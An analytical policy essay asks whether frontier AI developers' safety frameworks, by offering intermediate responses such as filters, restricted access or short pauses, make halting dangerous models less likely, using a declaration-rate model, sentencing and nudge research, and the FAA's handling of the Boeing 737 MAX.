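# Whether graduated response options make frontier AI developers less likely to halt

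## Thresholds, halts and the responses in between

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model abilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. The abilities listed most often are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. For each ability, the developer sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level that calls for a response. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, when it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

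METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) offered developers a "potential menu" of safety practices, including thresholds with safeguards agreed beforehand and preparations to pause if those safeguards were missing. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on these voluntary documents.

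### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. His example is a model whose advice could give a would-be attacker a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from the released version. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone who has them can undo the model's safety training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither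 release nor keep the model until it can, which Karnofsky thinks probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs.

Frameworks provide for a halt in the delay clause, which is firmer in some versions than in others. The strict version in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires a developer to halt development or deployment until the safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as Carnegie Endowment quotes it, was looser. The company would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, to keep a model from reaching a dangerous level without safeguards. DeepMind could therefore keep its promise without stopping anything. OpenAI's requirements depend on the severity of the threshold. A model at its "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at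 "Critical" needs them during development as well. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

Some frameworks also contain an escape clause that lets a developer relax its commitments if rivals do not keep similar ones. Under a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. The reasoning was that it would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how high that total was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives rivals a larger role by making the company's promises to delay depend on its competitors' positions. Readers disagree about whether the if-then form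 allowed such exceptions from the start. One commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* granted that Karnofsky's wording is not explicit about pausing alone, but thought it would be odd to read into it an unstated "unless other groups are not also delaying".

### What counts as a halt

A halt means stopping the training, internal use and release of a model, or of all more capable models, until a stated condition is met. Halts can differ in which activities they stop, how widely they apply and how long they last.

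Halts differ in what they stop, how many models they cover and when they end. The UK government distinguished between continued training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, public release, adding tools or internet access, and irreversible steps such as publishing the weights. Halting internal use can matter because a model can do harm before any customer sees it, for instance if someone steals it. A halt can cover a single model or every model at or above its capability level. It can last until a condition is met, such as passing a security review, or until a set date. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, if a model needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would train nothing of comparable or greater capability until that security was in place. This rule covered only training, and separate rules governed release.

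A partial halt means stopping some of these activities, or stopping all of them for a short fixed time. Some hypothetical cases show how hard it can be to tell one from the other.

Suppose a company finishes training a model and finds that it can talk a novice through making a pathogen. In a full halt, the company cancels the release, bars its own staff from using the model and stops training anything more capable until an outside reviewer has approved new safeguards. In a partial halt, it might take the same steps but let its engineers keep using the model to write code. Customers still could not misuse the model, but thieves would have running copies to target and the company would keep much of the model's value. The company could describe either halt in a press release as "pausing the model".

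A second company stops all work on its model for thirty days and plans to resume on day thirty-one, whatever its tests show. This is also a partial halt, because it ends on a set date. It becomes a halt if the managers decide on day thirty to stay stopped until the safeguards pass. Nobody outside the company could have known on day one whether it would be a partial halt or a halt.

A third company shelves one model entirely until its safeguards are ready, but keeps training a more capable successor. Under the definition, this is the narrowest kind of halt. If the company releases the successor four months later with the same dangerous ability and no better safeguards, the halt will have delayed the release of that ability by four months.

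### The menu

An intermediate response to a threshold is one that burdens the developer more than continuing unchanged but less than halting. The menu is the full set of responses that a framework, a law or established practice makes available at a threshold. The table lists responses from least to most burdensome.

| Response | What it costs the developer | What risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Staff time, and some delay if release waits for the results. | The model is as dangerous as before, though the developer knows more about it. |
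| Published risk report | Staff time and possibly bad publicity. | Outsiders learn of the danger, but the model and its users stay the same. |
| Stronger safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring | Engineering work, computing power, and customers whose harmless requests the filters block. | Users may find ways round the safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights can remove them. |
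| Tighter security | Many more security staff and slower daily work for researchers. | Customers can still misuse the model, and the most capable states may still break in. |
| Restricted access | Sales to everyone outside the approved group. | Approved users may misuse the model or lose their accounts to attackers. |
| Delayed release | Revenue, and ground lost to competitors. | Theft and internal use remain possible, and the other risks return on release unless the safeguards have improved. |
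| Withdrawal of a released model | Revenue, reputation, and customers whose products stop working. | The weights still exist, and earlier misuse has already done its harm. |
| Partial halt | Lost research time or sales in whichever activity stops. | Whatever continues stays risky, and a fixed pause may run out with nothing solved. |
| Halt | All income and research progress from the model, for an unknown time. | Thieves may still reach stored weights, and competitors may build the same thing. |

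This ranking of responses by cost is approximate. A week's delay can cost less than a security programme, for which Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. More expensive responses also do not always give more protection. A developer facing both theft and paying customers who ask for a toxin needs both tighter security and a filter, because each measure addresses only one of these dangers.

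Anthropic's 2025 policy included a short list of graduated responses. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could supply at once, executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. Among measures that met this standard, the company would choose those that changed least for customers. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if interim measures failed, and it expected that this "should rarely be necessary".

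*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives an earlier and longer list of twenty ways to restrict or shut down a model after its release. A developer can block abusive users or admit only approved ones. It can cap the number of prompts, users or applications. It can filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, or limit how far the model acts on its own. It can forbid high-stakes uses or cut the model off from other software. Four others are forms of shutdown: taking the model off the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and barring its return until an independent review approves it. These measures depend on the developer controlling access, so most are useless once the weights are public.

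O'Brien and his co-authors graded the list to spare customers needless disruption and to make it easier for a developer to act as a precaution. They noted that a shutdown can break customers' products and send those customers to a competitor, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, but few people depended on either by then. The authors feared that companies would grow less willing to pull models as more businesses came to rely on them. They also allowed for cases where a milder measure would not be enough. In one of their scenarios, attackers trick a model into giving out a method for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could hijack those accounts and removes the model completely.

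The EU has a legal counterpart in the safety chapter of its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that those duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safety or security measures, and reassess the risks. The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and opening access in stages, starting with vetted users. A company that goes ahead must justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office.

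Nearly every row of the table has an equivalent in the Code. The exceptions are among the more expensive responses. The Code's rule against proceeding covers development and use, so it can lead to a halt, but the specific steps for an unacceptable model don't include stopping a training run or barring staff from the model. The Commission's own enforcement powers, which include ordering recalls, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

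### Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold

The response options usually become available once the developer has decided whether its model has crossed a threshold. A declaration is a developer's statement that a model has crossed a threshold, or that the developer cannot rule this out. It is a precautionary declaration if the developer cannot rule out the crossing and acts as if it had happened. If the developer instead finds that the model has not reached the threshold, the framework calls for nothing new.

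Precautionary declarations matter because tests of dangerous abilities are rarely conclusive. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. The company anticipated that this uncertainty might last for "a substantial period". Other developers faced the same uncertainty. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

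A negative finding can differ little from a precautionary declaration. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which the policy would have required in some form only after a crossing. Anthropic thus gave an intermediate response without making a declaration. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework made the final decision on such questions, so the people deciding worked for the company that would bear the consequences.

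### Two views of the menu

According to the off-ramp argument, graduated response options make developers less likely to halt. Managers who can only carry on or halt must halt if they cannot defend carrying on. If they can also add filters, limit access to vetted users or pause for thirty days, they can respond to a warning with one of these measures and keep most of the business running. In some of these cases, they would otherwise have halted.

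The honest-declaration argument concerns an earlier step, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers make this decision about their own models, on evidence that they can often read either way. If declaring a crossing means a halt, everyone involved has a strong reason to find that the model falls just short, and then no safeguard follows. Developers will declare more of the crossings that occur if the required response is one they can accept, such as better filters and more security staff.

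## How to tell whether a menu of responses makes a halt less likely

The off-ramp argument and the honest-declaration argument concern different steps of the same process, so both can be right. A developer normally halts only after it has declared a crossing, which means that the chance of a halt after a true crossing is the product of two rates:

chance of a halt = declaration rate × conditional halt rate

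The declaration rate is the share of true crossings that the developer declares. The conditional halt rate is the share of declared crossings that end in a halt. According to the honest-declaration argument, a menu raises the declaration rate, and according to the off-ramp argument, it lowers the conditional halt rate. Halts become more common if the declaration rate rises by a larger factor than the conditional halt rate falls, and rarer if it rises by a smaller factor.

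### A worked example

This table uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, to compare what happens after 100 true crossings under a rule that offers only a halt and under a menu of responses.

| What the developer does | Halt as the only response | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Declares and halts | 10 | 4 |
| Declares and takes an intermediate response | 0 | 76 |
| Declares and carries on unchanged | 10 | 0 |
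| Does not declare | 80 | 20 |

When a halt is the only response, developers declare 20 crossings and halt after 10 of them. In the other 10 cases, the company admits the crossing, then invokes an escape clause or rewrites its policy. With the menu, developers declare 80 crossings but halt after only 5 per cent of them, so halts fall from 10 to 4 even though declarations quadruple.

To get 10 halts out of 80 declarations, developers would have to halt after 12.5 per cent of them. That is the break-even rate in this example. In general, a menu makes halts rarer when

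new conditional halt rate ÷ old conditional halt rate < old declaration rate ÷ new declaration rate

If declarations double, for instance, halts become rarer only if the conditional halt rate falls by more than half. But a company that already declares 80 of every 100 crossings can increase its declarations by at most a quarter, so it will halt less often if its conditional halt rate falls by more than a fifth. A menu is therefore most likely to reduce halts at companies that declared most crossings before adopting it.

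The conditional halt rate can fall even if no company chooses a lesser response instead of halting. Suppose all ten of the original halts still happen, and the menu brings in 60 more declarations from companies that would never have halted. The rate then drops from 50 to 12.5 per cent. In the example, only the further drop from 12.5 to 5 per cent reflects halts that the menu displaced.

Outsiders can count declarations and public halts, but not the true crossings that developers missed or kept quiet about. Even the developer may not know whether a crossing was real. Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky, who by then worked at the company, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Nobody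 can yet say whether that declaration was a response to a true crossing or a false alarm. Researchers could get a rough count of true crossings by retesting old models with better methods. Until they do, the number of halts is a poor measure of how likely developers are to halt, because models become more capable every year and probably cross more thresholds. Three halts in a year with thirty crossings would be a lower rate than two halts in a year with ten.

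### Fewer halts need not mean more risk

Suppose that each crossing that gets no response carries one unit of risk, that a halt removes all of it, and that an intermediate response removes a share *r*. With a halt as the only response, the ten halts remove 10 units. With the menu, four halts remove 4 units and the 76 intermediate responses remove 76 × *r*. The menu removes more risk in total once *r* exceeds 6 ÷ 76, or about 8 per cent. Filters that cut the risk from each model by a tenth would be enough, even with six fewer halts.

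That figure is low because 70 of the 76 intermediate responses occur where the developer would otherwise not have responded, and only six occur where it would otherwise have halted. The figure rises quickly under less generous assumptions.

Some safeguards appear to reduce risk but don't. If a safeguard that works removes half the risk, more than 12 of the 76 have to work for the menu to leave less risk than the old rule. If none works, the menu leaves 6 more units of risk. The result is even worse if managers trust a useless filter and so release a model they would otherwise have kept in-house, since *r* is then negative.

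Crossings also differ in how dangerous they are. If the six lost halts involved models ten times as dangerous as the rest, the menu loses 60 × (1 − *r*) units of protection on those six and gains 70 × *r* on the others, so *r* has to exceed 46 per cent for a net gain. This assumption is the most damaging one for the menu, but it is plausible, because a company under a halt-only rule would presumably save its few halts for the models it feared most.

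Developers might also have added some protection without declaring anything, as Anthropic did with its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. If such measures would have removed a tenth of the risk in the 70 cases without a halt, an intermediate response must remove more than 17 per cent of the risk.

The case for a menu is stronger when a halt would remove less risk. In its original post on safety frameworks, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes, METR warned that frameworks could fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved ahead. If a halt by one company removes only half of the risk, because a competitor soon releases something similar, the figure for *r* falls to about 4 per cent. If a halt removes none of the risk, any intermediate response that does some good is better than halting.

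### Replacing a halt or replacing nothing

Real decisions are not already sorted into the six and the seventy. A company that adds filters after a bad test result might have halted if filters had not been an option, or it might have carried on anyway. Criminologists have studied the same problem for decades. From the 1970s, American states introduced punishments between prison and probation, such as boot camps, house arrest and intensive supervision, partly to save prison space. *Intermediate Sanctions in Sentencing Guidelines* (Tonry, 1997), a review for the US Justice Department, found that judges often gave these punishments to people who would otherwise have received ordinary probation, a pattern criminologists call net widening.

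Whether the programmes met their goal depended on the mix of offenders they took. Tonry reports a calculation by the researcher Dale Parent for a 200-bed boot camp. If 40 per cent of its graduates later went to prison, the camp saved prison space only if at least 80 per cent of its participants would otherwise have gone to prison. Officials commonly regarded a share of 50 per cent as a success.

Net widening is a failure for a prison planner, but its equivalent in AI is a gain for someone worried about dangerous models, because it adds a safeguard where there would have been none. Some lawyers take a similar view of punishment. *Suspended Sentences and Free Standing Probation Order in U.S. 2019* (2021) says in a footnote that net widening is "not a bad thing" if the new sentence fills a real gap between existing ones.

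It is harder to find out what would have happened without the milder option. Supporters of Georgia's intensive supervision programme credited it with saving the cost of two prisons, until it emerged that many participants were low-risk offenders who would have got probation anyway. In Florida, analysts argued that house arrest mostly replaced prison, because the state's sentencing guidelines called for confinement in those cases. Tonry rejected this inference because the best evidence was that Florida judges did not feel much bound by the guidelines. The same objection applies to safety frameworks, since a written rule that requires a halt does not show that the company would have halted.

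A randomised comparison would settle the question, but when the research organisation RAND tried one for sentences that judges imposed directly, the judges refused to accept the random assignments, and developers would surely refuse too. In criminal justice, the clearest evidence came from programmes in which prison officials chose participants from among people already in prison, so it was clear that the new punishment replaced time in prison.

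For AI developers, the counterpart would be a record of the decision. Filters replaced a halt if a board had approved the halt and an executive then proposed filters instead, but not if the safety team requested them as an alternative to releasing the model unchanged. Without such records, outsiders could compare companies that had similar test results but different menus of responses, though few cases would match closely.

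### Ending the matter or buying time

An intermediate response can close a case or postpone the decision about whether to halt. In the example above, if six of the 76 intermediate responses later turned into halts, the menu would produce ten halts, as many as the old rule. The conditional halt rate therefore has to include halts that come months after the declaration. Counting only the responses chosen in the first week would overstate how often intermediate responses replace halts.

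Milder measures can also uncover evidence that leads to stricter ones. In the punishment programmes that Tonry reviewed, officers watched participants more closely and so caught more of them breaking the rules. In many boot camps, between a third and a half of participants failed to finish and went to prison as a result. A developer that starts monitoring its users might likewise learn that attackers are getting round its filters and decide to halt.

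Suspended sentences have this escalation built in, because the offender goes to prison only after breaking the conditions. New South Wales, Australia, introduced them as an alternative to prison. Using monthly data for 2002 to 2013, *The effect of suspended sentences on imprisonment* found that every 10 additional suspended sentences were associated with 3 to 4 additional people in prison, after adjusting for the number of convicted offenders. This may be partly because judges were becoming harsher, which would have raised both numbers. The result still counts against the assumption that adding a lower step must reduce use of the step above it.

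The evidence to look for is what a developer does when a temporary measure ends. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. As with the thirty-day pause described earlier, outsiders can tell whether such a pause gave the company time to make a real decision only if it publishes what the safeguards must achieve and whether they achieved it.

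### Adding lower steps or removing the halt

A company can add milder responses while keeping a halt as its strongest one, or it can remove the halt. At least two of the frameworks tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* keep a halt to development as their strongest response. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without safeguards, but does not commit to pausing development. It is also unclear whether "deploy" covers use inside the company.

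American death penalty law can be used to test whether adding a less severe option makes people choose the most severe one less often. Nearly every state introduced life imprisonment without parole, and many observers expected juries to choose it instead of death. Because states introduced it in different years, *The State of the Death Penalty* (Desai and Garrett 2019) could compare death sentences before and after the change, controlling for homicides and for lasting differences between states. The new sentence was associated with fewer death sentences, but the effect was small and varied between statistical models. It was less than half as large as the effect of setting up a state office to defend people facing execution.

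Looking at a single state would have been misleading. In Texas, death sentences fell after the 2005 change, but they had already been falling at much the same pace. In Virginia, they rose for almost ten years after the 1995 change. Desai and Garrett also point out that some states did not require judges to tell jurors about the new option, which would have weakened its effect.

Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to interpret because it added flexible responses and removed the required halt at the same time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger for stopping training and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. If Anthropic halts less often from now on, either change could be the cause. Comparing it with developers that added lower steps and kept a required halt would help separate the two, but there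 are only about a dozen frameworks and very few halts, too few for the kind of analysis that was possible for the states.

Individual decisions can be more informative. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even when its policy does not require a pause. A voluntary pause under the new policy would show that dropping the requirement had not stopped Anthropic from pausing. If Anthropic never paused, that would show less, because the old requirement might not have produced a halt either. Karnofsky argues that companies were not planning to halt on their own, regardless of their policies. If he is right, the chance of a halt was already close to zero, so the change could hardly reduce it.

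A required halt can matter even if it never happens, because the prospect of one pushes a company to get its safeguards ready. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he calls it an open question whether published safety goals will motivate safety work as strongly without the threat of delay, though he is fairly optimistic. He also concedes that a flexible policy gives a company "flexibility to do nothing".

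In the worked example, if the menu has no halt and all 80 declarations end in intermediate responses, each response must remove more than 12.5 per cent of the risk to match the ten halts under the old rule, up from 8 per cent when four halts remained. Removing the halt therefore raises the standard safeguards must meet, and may also weaken the pressure to build good ones.

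## The argument that intermediate options draw developers away from stopping

The off-ramp argument has four steps:

1. Managers under commercial pressure look for the cheapest response they can defend.
2. A middle option that a policy already lists is easier to defend than one they invent on the day.
3. Once the managers have taken it, they and the people watching them feel less pressure to do more.
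4. Some cases that would have ended in a halt therefore end in something milder.

Suppose a company's tests show, days before launch, that its new model can plan attacks on power grids. If the company's framework lists release to vetted customers as a permitted response, managers may choose it without anyone mentioning a halt. They could then launch on schedule to a smaller group, comply with the policy and tell reporters that they acted on the warning.

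Three psychological effects could draw managers away from stopping. Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure people see to influence their later judgments. If a policy mentions a thirty-day pause, managers may start from thirty days when they decide how long to stop, and six months will look extreme. The compromise effect makes an option more appealing because it lies between two others, so vetted release looks moderate beside a full launch and a halt, whatever its merits. The sense of having done enough makes people less interested in strong measures once a weaker one is in place or within reach. Deleting "thirty days" from the policy might prevent anchoring but would not change the other two effects. The experiments below are relevant to the compromise effect and the sense of having done enough. None of them tested anchoring, so its part in the argument is conjecture.

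### The appeal of the middle option

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option supported by the best reasons. He asked 372 students on marketing courses to choose between products, each described by two figures. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair within two years. When one alternative had fewer functions but was more reliable, and the other had more functions but was less reliable, 48 per cent of students chose this calculator. Only 26 per cent chose it when both alternatives had more functions and were less reliable, which put it at the end of the range. Across five kinds of product, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points from being in the middle. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) calls this effect the most prominent form of extremeness aversion, a reluctance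 to choose either end of a range.

Managers have to answer for their choices, so it matters whether the compromise effect grows under scrutiny. Simonson told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality. In a pilot with 147 students, those who expected scrutiny showed a stronger effect. In the larger experiment, the difference averaged 2.6 points and was not statistically significant.

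He then asked another 100 students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They expected middle options to draw less criticism, but did not think them easier to justify. When asked whom they would criticise more, 65 picked a student who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked one who tends to choose them. Some described the latter as "wishy washy". A middle option thus seems to protect people from blame more than it helps them justify their choice. A manager who releases a model to vetted users may avoid complaints from both the sales team and the safety team without being able to explain why vetting is enough.

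The students who chose a calculator in a class exercise risked nothing, whereas directors deciding whether to halt development have lawyers, weeks to think and large sums at stake. More thought might not remove the tendency to choose a middle option, though. When Simonson had 21 graduate students think aloud, those who settled on a middle option talked for longer and mentioned the difficulty of the decision more often than those who chose an extreme.

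A bigger problem is that we can't tell from the compromise effect what people who choose the middle option would have chosen without it. Simonson compared how often people chose the same product when it was in the middle of a range and when it was at the end. A menu of graduated responses instead adds a new option between continuing and stopping, and the managers who choose it might otherwise have continued. Experiments on jurors who can choose a lesser verdict come closer to testing this.

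The compromise effect can even favour caution. If a company is deciding between carrying on and adding filters, putting a halt on the list turns filters into the middle option. This can work even when the extreme option is unavailable. Simonson showed students some batteries that they could not choose. When one of these made a 12-hour battery the middle option, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery, against 40 per cent otherwise. Likewise, listing a full halt that no executive would order might make a partial halt look reasonable.

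### Listed and improvised options

Developers can invent a middle option if their policy does not list one. A company whose framework said only "halt" could quickly build a filter and announce that the risk had fallen below the threshold. Anthropic did something similar when it published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 without declaring that the model had crossed a threshold. If improvising is this easy, removing intermediate options from policies will not lead to many more halts.

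Listing an intermediate option in a policy changes who has to make the case. An executive who prefers filters has to justify departing from a policy that demands a halt, but if the policy lists filters, an employee who wants a halt has to explain why they are not enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy made a halt even harder to argue for, because executives choosing between adequate interim measures had to prefer the one that changed least for customers.

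Simonson's experiments cannot measure the advantage of having an intermediate option in writing beforehand, because participants were shown every option. That advantage probably depends on how much a company suffers for breaking its own rules. A developer will hesitate to improvise if it expects a lawsuit or a staff revolt, but it gains little from having the option in writing if it can quickly amend its policy.

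### The sense of having done enough

Economists have had a similar dispute about climate policy. Some feared that governments would adopt nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, instead of more effective taxes. Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges, objected in 2017 that the only source cited for such a view was a newspaper opinion piece. Three researchers responded with six experiments, and they describe the exchange in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*.

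Researchers asked participants to imagine themselves as policymakers. In the first experiment, all 201 participants read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Half could adopt the tax or nothing, and the researchers told them that no other policy would pass. The rest could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 per cent among those who could not choose the nudge and 55 per cent among those who could, even though the latter group could adopt both.

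Later experiments made the tax sound more painful, changed the order of the questions about the two policies, or tested pension policies instead, with automatic enrolment in a savings plan as the nudge and an expansion of social security as the stronger policy.

| Version | Support for the stronger policy without the nudge, or asked first | Support with the nudge available, or asked after it |
|---|---|---|
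| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, same description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| Painful tax, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Painful tax, unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied, climate | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, pensions | 59% | 41% |
| Policy-school graduates, climate | 76% | 59% |
| Policy-school graduates, pensions | 64% | 54% |

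The drops in both repeats and in the graduates' answers on pensions were too small to rule out chance at the usual standard, but they all ran in the same direction. The unrelated nudge made no difference, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Including 641 policy-school graduates partly addresses the worry about using ordinary volunteers, because more than half had held jobs involving public policy. But their choices were hypothetical, and none of them had a product launch at stake.

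The prospect of the nudge seems to have been enough to weaken support for the tax. Among participants who decided on the nudge before they heard about the tax, 43 per cent supported the tax, about the same as the 45 per cent among those who decided on both together. Question order alone cannot explain the result, because asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

In the last experiment, the researchers tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when they asked about it first and 60 per cent when they asked about the nudge first. It returned to 72 per cent when they explained how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, and to 73 per cent when they pointed out that the revenue could be used to reduce other taxes. Support for the nudge hardly changed, so people supported the tax in addition to the nudge.

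Both remedies have counterparts for AI developers. A framework could require the company to publish, next to each intermediate response, how much of the risk would remain. Governments or rivals could also reduce what a developer loses by halting, for instance through an agreement to stop together.

If a menu cut the conditional halt rate by the same proportion as the nudge cut support for the tax in the first experiment, the rate would fall by just over a fifth. Under the break-even rule, a company that had declared only 20 of every 100 crossings would need to declare 26 to offset that drop. Nobody knows whether executives react as strongly as the volunteers did, but with displacement of this size, a menu could still substantially increase halts at secretive companies.

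### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and a software system called MCAS had wrongly pushed it down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether other 737 MAX aircraft could keep flying.

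On 7 November the FAA chose a middle option. It let the planes keep flying and issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots of an existing procedure for regaining control. The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had already concluded that the lasting fix was a redesign, so the directive only had to cover the months until Boeing finished one.

On 3 December FAA staff estimated the danger if Boeing did not fix MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the roughly 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The committee says this was the risk even with the directive in force, but ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) describes it as the risk "without the agency's intervention". The FAA had a figure for the danger left by its middle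 option only if the committee's reading is correct.

The estimate works out to one crash every two years. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and that Boeing was working towards 12 April. At that rate, one would expect about 0.3 crashes in the seven months to July, and fewer still because the fleet was then less than a tenth of its projected size. An official who looked only at those months could have thought the directive adequate.

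That comfort depended on the staff's assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome "catastrophic". House investigators found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. An independent report later faulted the agency's method for relying on subjective judgments where it lacked data, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. A developer that assumes its filters will stop 99 out of 100 attackers could make the same mistake.

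Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX planes in the months after the first crash. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Regulators in China, Britain, France and several other countries grounded the model within two days. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the plane, then grounded it the next day, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

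Officials' explanations fit the claim that a middle option relieves the pressure to do more. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA by the end of 2019, defended the decision not to ground the plane by saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that the FAA said it had used the December estimate to validate the directive, which it had issued almost four weeks before the estimate. The agency therefore treated the estimate as support for a response it had already chosen rather than as a reason to reconsider that response.

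In the carbon-tax experiments, people went back to supporting the stronger policy when they learned how little the weaker one would do. The FAA had such information, but it may not have reached the people who needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The committee never established which senior officials had known about it. In February 2019 Bahrami was still telling members of Congress that the first crash was a "one-off".

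It is harder to show that the FAA would have grounded the plane if it had had no directive to issue. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, so the agency might have let the plane fly anyway. The transport department's inspector general found that the agency hesitated even after the second crash, waiting for more detailed data, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. An agency that wanted proof of a link after two crashes would probably not have grounded the plane after one. But Boeing's 787 had been grounded in 2013 after two battery fires, so a grounding was conceivable.

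HSToday reported that the inspector general also judged the FAA's response consistent with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. This supports the claim about listed options, because officials who had followed the normal procedure had an answer for their critics even though a second plane had crashed.

The grounding also gave people time to find faults unrelated to the crashes. Over the next 18 months they found wires that were too close together and a flight-computer fault that could move the tail stabiliser without MCAS. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered planes it inspected. Halting an AI model would similarly give its developer time to look for other dangers, with less pressure to keep customers supplied.

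### The alarm value of a halt

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which worried Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal to people outside the company that it took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to address the competitive pressure on all developers. In their view, if Anthropic instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and defends releasing the model anyway, that "will not trigger the same reaction".

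A company that gives up months of revenue by stopping shows that it believes its own warning. Readers have less reason to take a worrying report seriously, because any company can publish one and keep selling.

If this is right, each halt that a menu displaces would have removed more than the risk from one model. Suppose the alarm from a halt leads other companies to remove twice as much risk as the halt itself does. Each of the six lost halts in the worked example would then have provided three units of protection instead of one, and the share of risk that each intermediate response must remove to make up for them rises from about 8 to 24 per cent.

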